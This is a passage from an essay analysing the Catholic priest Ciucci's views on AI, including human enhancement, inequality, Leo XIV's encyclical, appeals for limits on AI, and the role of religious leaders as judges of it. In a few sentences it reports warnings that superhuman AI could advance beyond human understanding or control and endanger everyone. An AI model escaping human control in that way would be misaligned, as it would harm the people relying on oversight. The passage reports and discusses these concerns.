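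Neither feature depends on how well a machine performs. A system could outperform every living mathematician and still have no body and no childhood among other people, so technical progress alone would not refute Ciucci. But the distinction offers little comfort to someone who fears losing a job, since an employer may care only about the output. Leo XIV made a similar distinction in his October address, where he quoted his own encyclical on AI.

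Ciucci most liked the note's account of human intelligence, which he said reminds readers how wonderful it is to be in the world and able to do things. He did not think the note's main value lay in separating people from machines.

### Human nature and enhancement

The other premise of the 2025 talk is that human nature is dynamic. Ciucci agreed that people must protect what is human, and said it would be terrible if they did not. But in his view, there is no finished version of the human being that must be left untouched. People move through history, and their situations and ways of living change, which he takes to be the meaning of "progress".

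This is close to the historical understanding of nature that Paglia defended in 2026 against Catholics who wanted fixed principles, though Ciucci put it more loosely. Most of his examples show only that circumstances change, which no one disputes. He moved from this point, without saying so, to the much bolder claim that human nature itself changes.

The difference matters for human enhancement, the use of technology to improve a healthy body or mind rather than cure an illness. Ciucci described a large debate over whether medicine should only heal or may also enhance, then asked why he should not improve the human condition if he could. He observed that most of his listeners had not come to the conference on foot, the "natural" human way to travel, but had used cars, trains and planes to live more effectively.

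The comparison shows that people already accept a great deal of technological help. It doesn't quite fit the disputed cases, because a traveller gets off the train, whereas a change to the brain or the genes remains. Ciucci needs the bolder claim about nature to cover those cases.

He set three conditions for enhancement. It has to be for everyone, and he saw a real danger that only a few of the ultra-rich would have it. It must not disadvantage other people, and here he mentioned the debate over data. Finally, digital technology should make life more personal and more human without taking away people's relationships. They should use it to meet each other and avoid ending up lonely. Loneliness was also his main worry when he spoke about assisted suicide in July 2026.

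All three conditions are about how people share a technology and live with it, and none rules out any kind of alteration as such. A safe memory implant that was free to all, exploited nobody and left friendships intact would pass, although many Catholic moralists would first want to know what it did to the person.

In his closing remarks, by contrast, Ciucci said that limits are part of the human condition and that people who dream of inventing "megarobots" or supermen are not very interesting. People live within their limits and share them, he said, and should use all their ingenuity to live there well and to love one another. The remark was pointed in a room concerned with disability, since it treats limits as something everybody has. He evidently wants technology to help people live with their limits rather than abolish them. But if human nature is always changing, some limits will change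 too, and he didn't explain how to tell which ones should stay.

By then he had reached the conclusion he would publish a year later. He told the conference that the serious question is where people want to go and how they want to get there. Guardrails would also be needed, but setting them was not the main issue.

### Inequality and "me first"

The condition that technology should be for everyone responds to an inequality that Ciucci thinks already exists. When SIR asked him whether there was a risk of unequal access to AI, he replied that it was now a fact. He said that people had hoped these technologies would make the world fairer and freer, but that in many cases the technologies have widened the gap between rich and poor.

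He made a related point to the news agency Adnkronos at the launch of a report on AI and management by the Italian organisation 4.Manager. AI systems cut across social classes, he said, in the sense that they use everybody's data. But he added that technologies that began with the ideal of lowering barriers are now producing new kinds of oligarchies.

He gave no figures on either occasion. He also conflated unequal access to AI with the concentration of wealth and power among its owners. A cheap chatbot might widen access while making its owners richer and more powerful. A policy to widen access, such as subsidies for schools, would not reduce that concentration.

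Ciucci told SIR that the widespread belief that technology can solve every problem leads countries and companies to compete. He said nationalist approaches that put "me first" do not work because AI is global and develops quickly. He wanted global dialogue, but admitted that the main multilateral institutions, including the United Nations, were in serious crisis. He did not say which body should take the lead or what countries should agree on.

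These answers make it harder to dismiss the ethics of wonder as cheerfulness. The faith in technology he criticises here is enthusiasm without judgement about where it leads, so he evidently knows that enthusiasm, like fear, can go wrong. He told SIR that the Church was reflecting "with healthy realism", free of both apocalyptic fears and easy reassurance.

### Why the Church takes part

Ciucci's explanation of why a priest speaks at technology conferences has stayed much the same. At a conference in December 2023, in remarks that Palmieri quotes, he said that the Church, faithful to the Gospel, looks after people. "Otherwise what is it doing in the world?" he asked. He said the Church has to deal with new technologies because they are changing people's lives significantly.

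He gave Adnkronos a more theological version of this argument. He said that because Christians believe in the incarnation, the doctrine that God became a human being and lived on earth, they too live in their own time, which is the time of AI. He often uses the verb "inhabit" in speech and writing, saying that God inhabits the earth, people inhabit the world through technology, and the religions inhabit public debate.

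He does not argue in any of these places that the Church knows better than engineers how AI works. He told Adnkronos that a change as general as this one needs technical, scientific and humanist knowledge together. In the 2026 article he makes a similar claim for the religions, which he says took up a secular subject to serve it, not to occupy it. He justifies speaking about AI by his concern for the people affected, as a trade union or a patients' group could.

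### Work, families and catastrophic risk

Ciucci has said little about AI and work, except that the fear of losing one's job is part of the story of AI as a rival. At the 4.Manager event he asked for a balance between the needs of scientific research and the care of individual people and social ties, but he did not say what a manager should do when the two conflict. He appears to have made no detailed public statement on AI in family life or in the lives of young people, which is surprising because he taught children for twenty years and then worked at the Council for the Family.

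He has also made no known statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or on people losing control of AI. The closest he comes is a remark about megarobots and supermen, an aside in a talk about disability. The 2026 article mentions fear of uncontrollable and destructive outcomes, but only as a motive for ethics, and he argues that it is a poor one in the long run. He doesn't discuss whether the danger is real, which it could be even if fear is a bad foundation for ethics.

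His own institution, the Academy, later took up the subject in a dialogue with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, held in the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that the leading developers aim to build superhuman machines and admit there is a good chance that everyone will die if they succeed. Russell wanted them to turn back before it was too late. In the same report, Pegoraro, speaking for the Academy, asked how people could guide AI so that it keeps serving the human person.

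## Where others differ from him: limits on AI and the role of religion

Others differ from Ciucci on whether an ethics of AI should start from goals or from limits, and on what standing religious leaders have when they speak about it. Most of them are not responding to him. The direct responses here are Ciucci's comments, in the 2026 article, on a summit of Christian and Jewish leaders and on the Muslim scholar Muzaffar Iqbal.

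### What Leo XIV meant by "disarmed"

Leo XIV dated his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and industrial capitalism. He presented it ten days later in the Vatican's Synod Hall. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), he said that AI must now be "disarmed" and no longer serve as "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". This sounds like the ethics of containment that Ciucci considers second best.

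But Leo added that people must also build if AI is to serve the common good. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the dicastery, called the future of AI "a building site" and said that its direction depends on human choices. Ciucci's image of a road and a destination would fit here. Benanti's language in Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown* is even closer to Ciucci's. He says that Christians who work in technology will find in the encyclical "not a set of rules, but a horizon of meaning". Ciucci also used "horizon" to describe what he thinks matters more than guardrails.

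The two differ more in their starting points. Ciucci starts with wonder at what technology can do. At the presentation, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the Vatican's head of doctrine, contrasted total trust in technology with "a life lived in faith, hope and charity". In this account, hope does not rest on technology. Fernández also said that limits are part of the human person, not a defect to remove, much as Ciucci had told the disability conference.

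Leo is also more concerned with power than Ciucci is. Benanti explains that Leo XIII objected to the control that a few unaccountable people had over the lives of millions, not to steam engines, and Benanti thinks the same is happening with computing. Ciucci has also complained of new oligarchies, but they are not part of his argument for wonder.

The journal accepted Ciucci's article on 16 March, two months before the encyclical, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on the encyclical since. In the article he describes Leo's earlier statements as a largely positive judgement on the technology, which therefore carries responsibility. This description is mild, given that Leo wants AI disarmed. The Academy had been more even-handed in the Holy See Press Office's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025), which describes both wonder at AI's achievements and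 concern about its problems.

### Whether people agree more easily on limits

The best reason to begin with limits is that people who want very different things from AI may still agree on what nobody should do with it. An evangelical pastor and an atheist engineer may never agree on what a good life is, but both can oppose building a machine that no one can switch off. Time is another reason, since a long discussion about goals could delay rules. Benanti told Decode39 that AI systems already shape access to work, justice and health care in ways that are hard to reverse, and that every year without adequate rules makes imbalances of power harder to correct.

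Several recent appeals support the argument. A round table of experts of many nations, backgrounds and faiths addressed *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) to Leo and other leaders that September. In the text published as Futura Network's *Fraternity in the age of AI*, they opposed developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public has clearly consented. The following month, Christian and Jewish leaders at the Rome Summit on AI Ethics took almost the same position, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

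In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates met on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo and called for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", as reported in Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*. Less than two weeks later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. Benanti also wants limits, and in Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* he calls for binding treaties and red lines under independent oversight. Ciucci accepts in his article that rules are necessary but does not propose a specific one.

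These groups have little else in common, so their agreement is some evidence that support for limits is broad. But people who sign such an appeal already favour limits, so we can't infer from their signatures what others think. The wording is also loose, and the signatories would still have to decide how safe is safe enough and how to measure public consent. Asking whether the public wants superintelligence also raises the question of goals again.

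People agree on vague goals just as easily. The leaders in Hiroshima all endorsed peace and human dignity. According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, members of the Rome Summit group met again in Athens in 2026 and agreed on a "pro-human" future for AI, whose aims include better education and cures for disease.

The history of nuclear weapons provides evidence both for and against Ciucci's prediction that people drop the rules they adopt out of fear. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, though they disagreed about what kind of society people should live in. That ban has lasted, which counts against his prediction. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, however, collapsed in 2019, long after the fears that produced it had faded. A test for AI would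 be whether companies and governments keep to a limit when doing so means losing money or an advantage, and whether they keep to it longer when they also share a goal.

Ciucci warns against the trap of requiring common principles before cooperating, which supports the other side's argument. A common destination is at least as hard to agree on as common principles, so people who wait to agree on one before putting up guardrails could fall into the same trap.

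He could reply that the leaders in Hiroshima did name goods they shared, even without a common theory behind them, and that nobody can place a guardrail without knowing what it protects. This is a good reply, but it also makes the order less important than he suggests, because a ban on mass surveillance, for example, already contains an idea of how free people should live.

### Algorethics after the encyclical

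Mioli (2026), in *Algor-etica e moral-algo in difesa dell'umano nell'era delle IA*, classes algorethics, the central idea of the Rome Call, as a guardrail on the machine's side, so it is not clear that it belongs with goals. Mioli, a church lawyer, considers it necessary but insufficient, because chatbots that talk like people can manipulate their users or make them emotionally dependent. He proposes a second guardrail for the users, which he calls "moral-algo". It includes experimental rules for removing human-like language from both the chatbot's answers and what people type. Mioli presents both guardrails as ways of protecting human dignity, whereas Ciucci expects people to resent a guardrail like bitter medicine.

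Giovanni Tridente has a different reservation. In the opening essay of SettimanaNews' dossier *Intelligenza artificiale*, written before the encyclical came out, he credits the Academy with bringing the Church into the debate early and trying to establish a common vocabulary. But he thinks this vocabulary is no longer enough, because AI has outgrown the formulas that first described it. He expected the encyclical to shift attention from making algorithms ethical to understanding and protecting human beings, and to treat algorethics as a first exploration rather than discard it.

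Tridente also saw influence moving to other people. The best-known figure in the Vatican's early work on AI was a Franciscan, evidently Benanti. Tridente now noticed the Dominican Éric Salobir, a former banker who founded the Minerva Dialogues, a Vatican series of discussions on technology.

Benanti told Decode39 that the encyclical was the culmination of a path that began with the Rome Call. He said the pope took up what the Holy See's academic and diplomatic bodies had developed and made it universal teaching. Benanti has a stake in this reading because the work is partly his, while Tridente was predicting the content of a text he had not seen. Both treat the Call as an early stage and disagree mainly about how much of it remains in the encyclical.

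The dicastery's account of the presentation lists no officer of the Academy among the speakers, which fits Tridente's view. The Vatican's new AI commission will provide better evidence, because it could adopt the Call's six principles or write its own. Ciucci's ethics of wonder could still apply in either case, because it concerns people and their aims more than algorithms.

### Partners or judges

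The Rome Summit on AI Ethics opened on 21 October 2025. The signatories of its joint statement included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Rabbi David Bashevkin. They asked for AI that is accurate, transparent, private and secure, and that serves human dignity and the common good. They also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems and protection for children. In a separate account, the National Association of Evangelicals adds demands that AI cite its sources and not replace spiritual authorities.

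Ciucci objects mainly to the end of the statement, where the signatories contrast themselves with "technical and material voices" and call themselves "essential judges" of AI's goodness. He sees distrust of the modern world there, and a fear that religious experience is in danger. He thinks the signatories become less willing to talk as equals and claim a higher moral standing for religion that nobody may question. He also complains that they base human dignity on religious traditions and leave out human rights, which the Rome Call cites.

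His complaint about human rights is wrong as stated. The signatories derive rights from human dignity in the passage he quotes. In the extracts published by Christian Daily, they affirm "fundamental rights", refer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and cite the Rome Call's three conditions for progress.

A narrower criticism still holds. The only right they name in the closing passage is the liberty to follow "Divine callings". They also trace human dignity to a Creator, a claim an unbeliever cannot accept. The Rome Call's secular wording avoids this problem.

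His view that the summit was defensive has better support. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) reports that Tyler Deaton, one of the summit's sponsors, called AI the greatest threat to religious freedom. He said that it attacks without rest: "We have to sleep. It doesn't."

But fear for religious freedom need not be self-interested. Kristine Torjesen, who signed for the Christian science organisation BioLogos, wrote about facial recognition that helps authorities find and arrest ethnic and religious minorities. The signatories were also concerned about discrimination, work and vulnerable people.

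One can argue for religions as judges of AI without claiming a higher standing for them, because believers are well placed to notice when a chatbot gets their faith wrong. Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, told the summit that more and more people learn about religion from AI. He called accurate and respectful portrayal of faiths "a public necessity" and said this does not impose religion on AI, according to Deseret News' *AI moral compass tool to evaluate responses about religion* (2025). A judge can also be more independent than a partner, who may hesitate to criticise a company whose cooperation he needs.

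Ciucci draws on Francis's 2020 speech about the Rome Call to argue for partnership. Francis said that believers have no ready-made answers to the new questions they face, and that their task is to walk with others and listen. This is sensible advice for people who don't build AI systems. An engineer who isn't religious also has little reason to accept a verdict based on faith.

Ciucci's own Church claims both roles. Mioli cites a canon of Church law that allows the Catholic Church to judge any human matter when fundamental rights or the salvation of souls require it. At the encyclical's presentation, Leo said that the Church has no technical answers but brings "a wisdom concerning the human" that is badly needed today. His tone was gentler than the summit's, but he too was claiming a special competence. Ciucci can fairly object to the manner of the Rome statement, but it is harder for a Catholic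 priest to object to religions passing judgement.

One project from the summit could provide evidence. Computer scientists from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities planned a tool to evaluate how AI programs deal with religion. If scholars of several faiths and of none agreed on the errors it found, and developers corrected them, judging would have worked without any claim to superiority. If each faith used the tool to demand flattering answers, Ciucci's suspicion would look justified. Similar evidence for partnership would be a product that a company changed because of its talks with religious leaders.

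### Hosts and guests

Partnership also depends on who organises the events. Ciucci said that the Holy See promoted all the interreligious events on AI, but his own article describes several in Britain that it did not promote. One was a commission on AI, faith and civil society, which met in London and Abu Dhabi in 2023 and 2024 with support from the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. The American Security Foundation organised the Rome Summit and its statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead* (2025). Gong, however, also thanked colleagues from Vatican City as hosts.

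Even in Hiroshima, the Academy shared the organising with bodies from other religions. Ciucci's claim that the dialogue continued mostly after the Rome and Hiroshima signings is better supported.

Iqbal raised a related point in 2023 in the journal *Theology and Science*, commenting on that year's signing by Christians, Jews and Muslims in Rome. According to Ciucci, Iqbal credited the Holy See with prompting Islam to think about AI and did not criticise the cooperation. He objected only to Francis ending his speech with a reference to the Virgin Mary, which he found unjustified at an interreligious event. Ciucci calls the analysis interesting and uses it to show that people can cooperate without agreeing on everything, but he neither defends the reference nor concedes the point.

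The sharpest recent complaint is about guests from industry. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*. The next day, in his La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana article *Il Papa e il miliardario ateo*, Zambrano (2026) asked where ethics ends and marketing begins. He compared the event to Leo XIII presenting his encyclical on labour beside the arms manufacturer Krupp. He would have accepted a developer at a seminar, but thought that speaking at the launch of an encyclical gave one company an advantage over its competitors. He also found Anthropic's agreement with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, awkward alongside a call for disarmament.

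Neither Olah nor the Vatican appears to have answered Zambrano, but their remarks at the presentation contain a partial reply. Cardinal Pietro Parolin said the Church wanted to listen to people "directly involved in this transformation". Olah said developers need outsiders who are "willing to say hard things". Tridente, writing before the event, had welcomed the invitation because it brought technical knowledge and industrial responsibility into the discussion. These are good reasons to hear from developers, but they do not explain why a single company should appear at the launch. Zambrano's objection to Olah's atheism does not strengthen his case on that point.

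Zambrano doesn't mention Ciucci, but his question applies to the RenAIssance Foundation, which offers companies a public signing with a Vatican body. It would help to know whether the companies that appear at such events also pay for them, and whether the hosts have ever publicly criticised one of these companies.
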